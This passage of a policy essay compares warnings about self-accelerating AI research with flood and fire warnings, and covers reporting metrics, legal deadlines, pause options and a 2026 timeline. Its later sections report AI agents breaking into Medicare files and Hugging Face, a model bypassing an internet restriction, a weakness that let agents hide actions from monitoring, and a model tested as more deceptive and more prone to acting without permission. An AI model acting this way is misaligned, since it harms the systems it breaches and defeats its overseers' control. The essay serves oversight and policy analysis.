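| Time | Partly clear. AI may do week-long tasks in 2027, but self-improvement has no date. | Almost missing. Companies "could be close". | Vague. "Within a few years". |
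| Guidance | Vague. An option to pause, with no trigger or adjudicator. | Vague. One request to one government, with no agency, budget or deadline. | Partly clear. Many measures, but no deadlines and no office responsible for each. |

All three are strong on source and weak on guidance, although guidance had more effect than source in the experiments. The adviser could believe the July letter and still not know whom to call. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, in The Business Times, quotes OpenAI's public reply to the letter, which was that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Because that reply sets no date, an official can agree with it and do nothing this year.

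Judging an open letter by the standards of a flood warning is a little unfair, because the two can serve different purposes. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. A vague text may suit that purpose better, since naming an agency and a deadline would probably have reduced the number of signatures. The signatories' personal comments also suggest how much they differed. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, while Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and called for a coordinated slowdown. The letter may work well as a social cue, but officials still need someone to tell them what to do.

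The three warnings are broadly consistent about the hazard, but they are not independent. Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the first and third and signed the second. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the second and co-wrote the third.

### Measures that could fill the gaps

Some of the vagueness comes from a lack of data. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that nobody systematically reports three basic figures: the share of AI research that companies have automated, the computing power they give to experiments that AI directs, and how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's own ideas. Anthropic's index is an attempt to measure the first, but officials cannot learn what is happening at its rivals from one company's ratings of itself.

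Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Alan Chan also led the GovAI paper. The measures fall into four groups:

- Experiments. These cover AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons between people, AI systems and mixed teams, tests of whether a company would catch an AI system sabotaging its research, tests for misaligned behaviour, and the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance.
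- Surveys. Staff would report how much AI helps them and how far companies rely on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run.
- Operating records. Companies would log how researchers spend their time, how often AI's work turns out to have defects, and any real attempts by AI systems to subvert research.
- Company figures. These are the number of researchers and the spread of their performance, the uses of computing power, the share of research spending that goes on computing, and a list of what AI systems may do without human approval.

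Several of these would make the hazard more concrete. Chan and colleagues define an oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If a company let AI make more of its high-stakes decisions in the same quarter that its reviewers found more defects in AI's work, the adviser could tell his minister that the company was losing control of its own research. That is much easier to act on than "progress may have doubled".

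No single measure would be enough, and companies may regard some of them as commercial secrets. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments build systems for confidential reporting, possibly with totals for the whole industry. Such totals would protect secrets but leave the location out of the warning, so an official would know that AI research was speeding up without knowing which company to visit.

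OpenAI has proposed a measure that could help with timing. In 2026 Pachocki argued in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should publish and compare the perplexity of their base models, i.e. models that have finished their initial training on a large body of data but not the later training that shapes how they behave. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. For a text of *N* tokens, its logarithm is

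$$\log \text{PPL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower values are better.

On OpenAI's main test set, drawn from its own code, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the logarithms are natural ones, GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50%. He wants developers to agree on a limit they will not cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

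A published trend would let officials estimate when the next model might reach that range, much as a river gauge lets a town estimate when the water will reach the bridge. But Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be, so officials would learn little about the hazard from the trend. It also wouldn't separate the effect of automation from other causes of progress. Pachocki attributes most of OpenAI's sharp improvement in 2026 to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation.

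Perplexity also misses important kinds of progress. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress in between came from later training and from models that reason step by step. Scores are also hard to compare across companies, which divide text into tokens differently and use different test data. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date, so there is not yet a score that would signal danger.

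### A vague note, rewritten

The note that reached the minister's adviser might have read as follows:

> Recent internal evaluations suggest that progress at the company may have doubled. If this continues, it could significantly affect safety and oversight. The government may wish to consider its options.

This version covers all five topics, with invented details:

> This is the company's safety lead, writing on Tuesday 13 October. Our AI models are improving about twice as fast as they did last year. At this pace we will finish a new model every three months, but the government's testing institute takes four months to test one. We could be using a model that can carry out serious cyberattacks before anyone outside has checked it. Please send two of the institute's testers to our office by 5 p.m. tomorrow. If they come, we will delay our next training run by up to two weeks so that they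 can check our figures first. Otherwise the run will start at 9 a.m. on Thursday. We have seen this change only in our own models and do not know about other companies. It would affect the institute first, then the agencies that rely on its tests. The public does not need to do anything now. We are not sure of the cause. We have five scores, which nobody outside the company has checked. We think it is 60% likely that our own AI is speeding up our research. If it is not, the new pace will probably fade. We will write again on 22 October, even if nothing has changed.

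The new note is roughly 1,100 characters long and would fit within the longest format that Bean and colleagues tested. The adviser no longer has to work out what has doubled or whether the matter can wait for next month's meeting. He will probably still want confirmation, but the note gives him a way to get it, and the run will be on hold while he does.

The new note was also harder to write, because the safety lead couldn't promise a delay unless the chief executive agreed, and somebody had to commit to the 60% figure. Vague wording often lets colleagues send a warning without settling their disagreements. A specific note can be wrong in more ways. If it gives the wrong start date for the run, the adviser may begin to doubt its other figures.

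### Firm about the action, open about the forecast

The rewritten note breaks one of the style rules, because its author admits she is unsure. In their tsunami paper, Sutton and colleagues repeat earlier advice that senders should convey information with certainty even when the impact is uncertain and conditions are changing. The tornado paper has a milder version, "as much certainty as possible". The advice makes sense for a flood, because a family that hears hesitation may stay at home, and leaving to spend an unnecessary night with relatives does little harm.

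A company that followed the advice to sound certain in a takeoff warning would mislead people. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic allowed for anything from a slight speed-up to a tripling. If a company announced that an intelligence explosion would begin in March, its warning would be less accurate. Officials would also hear conflicting messages as soon as an adviser called a scientist who disagreed.

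The safety lead can avoid most of this conflict by being firm about what she wants the adviser to do and open about what she expects to happen. She can be sure of the first without being sure of the second. Let *p* be the probability that AI research is accelerating itself, *B* the harm that an action would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the action. The action is worth taking when

$$p > \frac{C}{B}$$

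Suppose an outside check costs 1 unit and would prevent 20 units of harm if the warning is right. The check is worth doing if the probability that the warning is right is above 5%. A safety lead may not know whether that probability is 20% or 70%, but she can recommend the check with complete confidence because the whole range is above 5%. A six-month pause that costs 15 units and would prevent 30 is worth it only above 50%, which falls within her range, so she can't honestly sound certain when recommending it.

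This approach therefore suits cheap, reversible actions much better than expensive ones. It could also fail if officials read "we are not sure" and stop there, and nobody appears to have tested it on officials. Putting the request before the doubts, as in the rewritten note, might help. At Three Mile Island, Harold Denton was open about the forecast but not firm about what residents should do.

Anthropic and the signatories of the July letter were tentative about both the forecast and the action. They could have been firmer about the action without claiming more certainty about the forecast. For example, they could have asked the US government to require every leading developer to start reporting, by a specific date, the three figures that RAND found missing. That request makes sense whether an intelligence explosion is two years away or never comes, because officials need the figures to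 tell which is the case.

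## How long organisations take to pass on and act on a warning

Even a note that covers all five topics has to pass through several offices. The safety lead needs her chief executive's agreement before she can send it, and the adviser needs his minister's before the government can respond. The total delay consists of six intervals, which different people control.

| Interval | What happens | Who controls it at a dam | Who controls it in AI research |
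|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The threat begins, and eventually someone notices. | The dam's operator | The developer, which runs the measurements |
| Internal confirmation | Colleagues decide whether it is real. | The operator's engineers | The developer's technical staff |
| Escalation | The news reaches someone with authority to issue a warning. | The operator's managers | The developer's managers |
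| Issuance | That person decides to warn and sends the message. | The sheriff | The chief executive |
| Official confirmation | Officials who receive the warning decide whether to believe it. | Sheriffs downstream | The adviser and his colleagues |
| Action | Someone starts a protective action. | Sheriffs and residents | The minister, or the developer if the minister can only ask |

Warning issuance delay covers internal confirmation, escalation and issuance. Protective action initiation time covers the last two intervals, part of which recipients spend milling, or seeking more information and conferring with others before they act. A ministry that responds faster can shorten only those two intervals, because the developer controls the other four. Officials may not know that any of those four has begun.

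### Oroville Dam

Researchers have timed households' responses to warnings much more often than officials' responses. *Warning Issuance, Diffusion and Public Protective Action Initiation* (Sorensen and Mileti, 2018) is an exception. It examines a near-disaster at Oroville Dam in northern California in February 2017. Sorensen and Mileti interviewed the sheriffs of three counties, phoned them again to fill gaps, and compared their answers with messages and other records.

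Heavy rain had filled the reservoir, and a hole had opened in the main spillway. Water began to flow over an emergency spillway that nobody had ever used or tested. At about 2 p.m. on 12 February, geologists thought erosion below it would reach its base within two hours. Managers at the top of the dam discussed what counted as an emergency and who could declare one. Phone reception was poor, so people travelled back and forth with news. At about 3 p.m. the incident commander saw photographs of the erosion at the command post. Some time later he asked whether the sheriff of Butte County knew, unaware that the sheriff was standing behind him. The sheriff had thought the incident was nearly over and had stopped on his way home to thank the staff.

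At a meeting half an hour later, a dam safety official said the erosion was advancing by 30 feet an hour and had about 30 feet to go. The sheriff asked whether anyone could give him a reason not to evacuate, and nobody did.

| County | Officials learned of the threat | They decided to warn | First warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butte, next to the dam | 3:30 p.m. | 3:50 p.m. | 4:21 p.m. | 51 minutes |
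| Yuba, downstream | 4:00 p.m. | 4:45 p.m. | 5:33 p.m. | 93 minutes |
| Sutter, downstream | 5:00 p.m. | 5:50 p.m. | 6:03 p.m. | 63 minutes |

These times are estimates, and at least one is doubtful. Sutter's sheriff recalled hearing from the state water department at about 5 p.m., but according to another part of the study, the Butte sheriff phoned both Sutter and Yuba counties after deciding to evacuate. If he reached Sutter at the same time as Yuba, about 4 p.m., Sutter's delay was about two hours.

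A bigger limitation is that Sorensen and Mileti measure the delay from when the officials who issue warnings first hear of the threat, which leaves out the time spent on internal confirmation and escalation at the dam. About 141 minutes passed between the geologists' first serious concern and Butte County's warning, and the sheriff knew of the threat for only the last 51. The spillway held, but by the geologists' first estimate, the erosion could have reached it 20 minutes before anyone told the public to leave.

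### What made the delay longer or shorter

No county had thresholds linking particular signs of failure to particular warnings, which Sorensen and Mileti think was the main reason the decisions took so long. Nobody had drafted a message in advance either, and writing one probably delayed Butte County's warning by 15 to 20 minutes. The only flood map at the command post was for the failure of the whole dam, so the sheriff had to guess which areas a spillway failure would flood. In Yuba County, the system for sending a warning through several channels at once failed.

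Butte County probably decided fastest because its sheriff could decide alone, had very little time and was in the room with the engineers. But three counties are too few to separate the effects of these factors, as the study acknowledges.

To reduce delays, *A Guide to Public Alerts and Warnings for Dam and Levee Emergencies* (Mileti and Sorensen, 2015) recommends written procedures for checking a threat, regular exercises, a deputy for anyone who might be unavailable, and as few people as possible in the decision. Officials decide more slowly at night and when a flood starts upstream and it is not raining where they are. Some hesitate to order an evacuation because they expect car crashes, but accidents usually fall during evacuations because traffic moves slowly and mostly in one direction.

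There is no good figure for a typical delay. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Emergency Planning Data*, a manual for software that estimates deaths in floods, uses a delay of 15 to 30 minutes, but only as an example of how to enter a range. The Corps has a separate term, hazard communication delay, for the time between identifying a hazard and telling whoever is responsible for evacuation. At Oroville, this was the longer part of the total delay.

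Needham, Sorensen and colleagues report that the Corps asked social scientists for help because estimates of deaths depend heavily on assumptions about warning and evacuation. They offer a questionnaire for estimating the delay. An AI developer could answer similar questions before it has anything to report, such as who may tell the government that research is accelerating, who decides when that person can't be reached, and whether anyone has drafted the note. In the invented October case the chief executive was travelling, so naming a deputy might have shortened the delay by several days.

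### The Eaton fire

On the evening of 7 January 2025, a fire driven by very strong winds broke out in the foothills near Altadena, outside Los Angeles. Within about an hour, the county ordered people in eastern Altadena to leave. People west of Lake Avenue received no order until after 3 a.m., and 18 of the 19 people who died were there, according to LAist.

The table is based on Los Angeles County's published account of the night, which was taken from a review by the consultants McChrystal Group. It also includes a call time from the group's later correction and the last entry from the county's *Timeline Overview of Eaton Fire*.

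| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:45 p.m. | Wind grounds all aircraft, so commanders can no longer watch the fire from above. |
| 11:23 p.m. | Field staff ring the command team. They later recall suggesting evacuation orders for the Altadena foothills as far as La Cañada. |
| 12:55 a.m. | The first confirmed building burns west of Lake Avenue. |
| 2:18 a.m. | Field staff report by radio that the fire appears to be moving west. |
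| 3:00 a.m. | Commanders tell the county's emergency office to send more orders. |
| 3:25 a.m. | The office sends the first orders for areas west of Lake Avenue. |
| After 5:00 a.m. | The main fire front crosses Lake Avenue, according to satellite images. |
| 5:42 a.m. | The county sends orders to five more zones. |

The length of the delay depends on which entry it is measured from. The first western orders came 67 minutes after the radio report, which is not much longer than Butte County took. They came two and a half hours after the first confirmed burning building and just over four hours after the phone call.

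The command team did not remember the suggestion that field staff said they had made by phone. An amendment to McChrystal Group's *After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) adds that field staff sent text messages at 11:30 and 11:32 p.m. The messages named only two zones, both already under evacuation orders, and did not mention Altadena or La Cañada. This weakens the field staff's account but does not disprove it, because they may have said more on the phone than they later texted.

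The official reviews are more favourable to the commanders than some other accounts. The county fire department commissioned a review from Citygate Associates, which found "no failure" to issue timely orders west of Lake Avenue. But a state-commissioned report concluded that the fire was heading for west Altadena earlier than people had believed, according to FSRI's *New Report Shows Fire Shifted Toward West Altadena Hours Before Official Accounts* (2025). The orders went out before the main front arrived, but too late to help anyone whose house had already caught fire from wind-blown embers.

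Giving a single time for the order also hides differences between neighbourhoods. In Hey SoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation decisions* (2026), Joy Chen, who runs a survivors' group, said her alert came at 5:45 a.m., which fits the county's 5:42 entry.

An AI developer could have the same argument with a government. It might say that it issued a warning within a week of confirming that its research had accelerated, while its safety lead remembers reporting the first odd score three months earlier. If she only mentioned it in conversation, there will be no record. A dated log of who reported what, and what the recipient decided, would let the company find out afterwards where the long delay was, although it would not speed up decisions at the time.

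### Kerr County

In the early hours of 4 July 2025, a flash flood on the Guadalupe River killed 117 people in Kerr County, Texas. Local officials learned of the danger late, even though the warning had gone out early. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Review of the National Weather Service's Actions to Support Kerr County* (2026) gives most of the times below. The 3:30 and 4:20 entries come from the sheriff's testimony, which PBS reported.

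| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:18 p.m., 3 July | Forecasters issue a flood watch, which means that flooding is possible. |
| 1:14 a.m., 4 July | They send a flash flood warning to mobile phones, radio and television. |
| About 3:00 a.m. | The river reaches flood stage at Hunt, a few miles downstream of a girls' summer camp. |
| 3:30 a.m. | A family stranded on a roof rings the county's dispatchers. |
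| 3:38 a.m. | Forecasters start ringing the county's emergency coordinator and the sheriff's office but get no answer. |
| 4:03 a.m. | They declare a flash flood emergency, their most serious alert. |
| 4:20 a.m. | The sheriff learns of the flood. |
| 4:32 a.m. | Forecasters reach the sheriff's office. |
| 5:10 a.m. | The river peaks at Hunt at more than 37 feet. |
| 6:19 a.m. | Forecasters reach the emergency coordinator. |

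The National Weather Service measures lead time, the time from its warning to the start of the flood. Lead time was 106 minutes at Hunt, well above the agency's target of 65, but 26 minutes at Kerrville, about nine miles downstream. The agency objects to applying the target to a single flood because the target is an average for all its warnings. The more important limitation is that lead time does not depend on whether anyone received the warning.

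The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the county judge, who heads the county's emergency management, and the emergency coordinator told state legislators they had been asleep and woke only after other local officials tried to reach them. Asked why he had not ordered an evacuation, the judge said, "It was too late," according to Good Morning America. He also said that nobody had forecast imminent extreme weather, but legislators pointed to the watches and warnings issued the day before.

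Forecasters did not start phoning until 144 minutes after the first flash flood warning. They had emailed almost 2,000 contacts at 2:45 a.m., but an email at that hour was unlikely to wake anyone. The unanswered calls also slowed the forecasters' own work, because they had hoped county officials could tell them what was happening. There was no river gauge upstream of Hunt on the branch that passed the camp. At 4:03 a.m. they stopped waiting and declared the emergency based on radar and rain gauges.

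The Office of Inspector General reviewed only the weather service, so its findings can't explain what happened inside the county. But the times show that the delay between agencies lasted hours, even though the warning took seconds to send. A developer that emails a takeoff warning to a ministry's general address may have a record only of when it was sent. The developer and the ministry could agree in advance that a warning counts as delivered only when a named official or their deputy has acknowledged it.

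### Leaders who hear a warning and do not act

Intelligence scholars have also studied leaders who receive a warning in time and still do too little. Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that the worst mistakes in famous intelligence failures were most often made by the leaders who received the analysis, and seldom by the people who collected the information. The evidence was usually ambiguous, and leaders read it in light of policies they had already chosen. They were also too busy to think about it for long.

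Betts doubted that reorganising intelligence services would help much, because each remedy creates its own problem. If analysts always report the worst case, leaders learn to discount their warnings. If an agency appoints someone to argue against every consensus, colleagues soon treat the objections as routine.

This explanation would fit a minister who has promised voters that AI investment will pay for hospitals. He may understand the adviser's note and still conclude that the company is exaggerating, because believing the warning would mean giving up his main economic policy. More evidence of the same kind would do little to change his mind.

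In *Warning about War* (2019), Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto challenge the habit of blaming leaders for ignoring warnings. They treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, and argue that its success depends on the type of conflict, the political situation and the relationship between the source and the recipient. A leader may reasonably ignore a vague memo from a stranger. After a war, historians can easily find the memo that predicted it and overlook others the same leader received about wars that did not happen.

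If Betts is right, a developer cannot do much to make the minister listen, and the government should prepare to act quickly once he changes his mind. If Meyer, De Franco and Otto are right, the safety lead can shorten the delay by getting to know the adviser long before she has bad news. Both accounts probably apply, since a trusted source can get a hearing from a reluctant minister without making the decision any easier for him. Both also rest on studies of war, so applying them to takeoff warnings is an inference, though it seems fairly safe for the minister's lack of time.

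### Two AI security incidents

Two security failures in the summer of 2026 give a rough idea of how long these intervals last in AI companies, although neither was a sign that AI research was accelerating itself.

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the files were opened. Detection took more than half of that time, between 44 and 74 days depending on when in August OpenAI found out. OpenAI took the remaining 10 to 40 days to confirm the incident internally, escalate it and issue the warning.

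The other incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began. So the victim announced the attack four days before the company responsible knew that it was responsible. (OpenAI later paused some of its training.)

Detection was probably much faster in the Hugging Face case because the victim noticed and had good reason to look for the intruder. When a company's research speeds up, there is no victim to report it. It is also hard to tell when the change began. A log can show whether and when an agent opened a file, but a safety lead needs scores from several models to distinguish a lasting acceleration from a month of unusually good results, and then has to rule out other causes.

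The Anthropic case suggests how long it can take to pass on and act on a warning. METR published its estimate in November 2026, more than a year after the faster period began. Most of that delay was unavoidable, because no one could have measured a year's trend after two months. But METR's examination took eleven weeks of that time, and Anthropic did not say it had met its threshold until about three months after its August risk report.

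However, a developer might suspect an acceleration sooner than a break-in, possibly within weeks, because it looks at its benchmark scores all the time but may never look at one agent's file requests among millions. Confirming the acceleration would still take longer than confirming a break-in.

### Legal deadlines

Three sets of rules give AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents.

| Rules | Deadline | When the clock starts |
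|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a "critical safety incident" |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that such an incident has occurred |
| The European Union's AI Act | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code of practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of a serious incident |

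All of these deadlines start only once the developer knows something, so none of them limits how long detection takes, which was the longest interval in the Medicare case. They also require the report to go to a particular authority. Opening the files probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California, because the definition mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Even if it had, the law would have required a report to a Californian office, not to Australia.

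None of the three sets a deadline for reporting that AI research is accelerating. The closest is a Californian rule that large developers must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer could mention the pace of research in such a summary, but the law does not require it. The European Union requires developers to notify it within two weeks when a model passes a threshold of training compute. Officials learn from this how much computing power went into one model, but not how soon the next will follow.

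Legislators could add a deadline for acceleration, but it would have to start from an event that a regulator can check. A deadline that started "when the developer realises that its research is accelerating" would lead to the same dispute as in the Eaton fire. The date on which an internal estimate first passes a stated figure would be easier to establish, although a developer could avoid the deadline by no longer making estimates.

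### What a delay costs

A few minutes mattered at Oroville because the water might have arrived within the hour. The harm from a delayed response to a takeoff warning depends on how fast AI is improving. The figures that follow are illustrations, not forecasts.

In June 2026 Anthropic put the doubling time of METR's time horizon, its measure of task length, at roughly four months. If that rate holds, a delay of *t* months multiplies the time horizon by

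$$2^{t/4}$$

The tasks that AI models can handle would become about 9% longer in the 15 days allowed for reporting, and 19% longer if the adviser waited a month for his next meeting. Over the 84 days of the Medicare case, they would become 1.6 times as long. A ministry that took six months to respond would be making rules for models that could handle tasks 2.8 times as long as those in the warning.

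Self-accelerating AI research would shorten the doubling time itself. Suppose each doubling takes 20% less time than the last. Four doublings would then take

$$4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + 2.05 \approx 11.8 \text{ months}$$

instead of 16. The same delay also becomes more expensive the later it falls. An 84-day delay at the start of this sequence still allows a 1.6-fold increase, but after four doublings it allows a 3.6-fold one. An office that handled its first takeoff warning in an acceptable time could be much too slow for the next, without having become any slower.

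The arithmetic cannot hold indefinitely, because if every doubling took 20% less time than the last, an infinite number of them would fit into 20 months. Something would have to slow the process before then. Doubling the time horizon also does not necessarily double the danger. A model that can work alone for two days instead of one may be no more harmful, or it may be the first that can carry out a serious cyberattack from start to finish.

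## Choosing a protective action

Suppose the adviser fully believes the rewritten note and takes it to his minister the same day. The minister agrees that the warning is serious and asks what the government should do. Sending two testers is easy, but the adviser has nothing to suggest if they find that the company is right.

In the Protective Action Decision Model, people who believe a warning must still know of a protective action, think it would work, and accept what it requires of them and how much help it needs from others before they take it. Residents beside a petrochemical plant can go indoors in a minute without anyone's permission, but a ministry's strongest options depend on cooperation from companies and foreign governments.

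The need for cooperation can rule out an action even for someone who fully believes the warning. By the earlier rule, an action is worth taking when *p*, the probability that AI research is accelerating itself, is greater than its cost *C* divided by the harm *B* that it would prevent. If the action works only when others join in, and they do so with probability *q*, the rule becomes

$$p > \frac{C}{qB}$$

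The six-month pause in the earlier example cost 15 units and would prevent a loss of 30. Suppose it works only if rival developers pause too, and the company puts the chance of that at 40%. Then *p* would have to be above 125%, which is impossible, so the company shouldn't pause first however sure it is of the danger. If it instead promises to pause once its rivals verifiably do, it pauses only when the pause will work, and the threshold falls to 50%. Anthropic took roughly this position in June. But every developer can make the same promise and then wait for the others. Unlike the pause in this example, a real one can do some good even if rivals continue, because the company can use the time to improve its own security.

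### The main options

People disagree least about actions that impose little burden. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* finds evidence for rapid progress towards full automation, but says much less is known about how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. The think tank still favours some preparation now, partly because a frightened public might otherwise push politicians into badly reasoned laws, such as broad bans on new data centres. Among other things, it wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and the power to advise senior officials directly.

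The table compares six options. Its ratings are judgements, since no study appears to have measured how officials or developers see them.

| Action | Do people know how? | Would it work? | Cost | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More measurement | Yes. METR has done it at Anthropic. | It reduces doubt but prevents no harm by itself. | Low | The company has to give access. |
| Disclosure | Yes. Companies already publish some figures. | It lets outsiders act, but may show rivals how to go faster. | Low to moderate | One company can start. Covering all of them takes a law. |
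| Limits on automated research | Partly. Anthropic's 14-day wait is the main example. | It acts directly on the loop, but nobody has measured by how much. | Moderate | One company can start, but its rivals may not follow. |
| Single-company pause | Yes. OpenAI and Anthropic both did it in 2026. | It gives one company time to fix problems while others carry on. | High for that company | Its own managers have to agree. |
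| Coordinated slowdown | No. Nobody has done it or agreed how to check it. | It would probably do the most, if everyone complied. | High, but shared | Rival developers, the US government and probably China |
| Preparation for rapid change | Partly. Emergency planners know the methods but not the hazard. | It reduces the harm without slowing research. | Low to moderate | Mostly the government's own departments |

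People preparing for earthquakes favour precautions that have other uses, and measurement and preparation both have this advantage. A well-funded testing institute would help with cyberattacks even if no intelligence explosion ever came. But a minister who chose only measurement and preparation would leave the pace of AI research unchanged. Preparation also has to happen before an intelligence explosion begins. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, quotes the warning in GovAI's September paper that once one begins, "the window for action may close".

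### August and September 2026

OpenAI announced the first of the pauses on 18 August. It had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* attributes the decision to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and to early findings that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyber risk. OpenAI used the time to secure its research systems and expand monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August.

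Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August, disclosed that the company had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Its models, too, had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry together govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. The heads of several rival companies agreed with him, but American politicians were less receptive. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. A day later President Trump called the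 claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax".

OpenAI's second pause began after 20 September, when a model in training bypassed an internet restriction and queried an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that a person was reviewing the incident within 18 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours because an automatic stop had failed. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

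Heads of government responded on 21 September with *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. It had 22 signatories, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). They asked companies for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and asked governments for common standards and shared incident reports. They also asked members of the United Nations to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

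The signatories did not define those thresholds or make binding commitments, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that they did not explicitly propose a slowdown. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called the statement an excellent first step. He wanted governments to press companies to limit self-improvement at once. He also wanted governments to invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China.

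The two absent powers, the United States and China, were talking to each other about AI. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reports that their economic officials discussed a channel for AI concerns on 20 September. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that, after Trump met President Xi Jinping that week, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a broader dialogue on AI. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The channel could help each government learn of an accident in the other country, but it does not limit how fast companies in either country develop AI.

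On 28 September OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and more likely to proceed without permission. The next day Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised outside evaluation. They also promised internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

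At a hearing of the Senate's subcommittee on disaster management on 30 September, Daniel Kokotajlo, who once forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, gave an even chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. In his opening remarks, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he called for much more transparency, and complained that METR could investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on site. He also suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic, which by recent estimates use about half of their computing power for AI research, cut that share to perhaps 10% and put the rest into safety work and products.

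### October to December 2026

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. By then, METR and Redwood Research had reported several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two evaluators had not checked the fixes. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra, but it had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December, according to thezvi.

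The November elections changed who in Congress could respond to Kokotajlo. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. Republicans will therefore lose the chair of the disaster subcommittee in January. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, considers automated AI research dangerous and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, it proposed a joint select committee with members from both chambers.

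By 1 December nobody had created the committee. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become House speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee. Schumer had not given his view.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) explains that a government could block models it judged unsafe, and that companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further. The speed limit would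 make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors. Anthropic itself waits 14 days, except for safety work.

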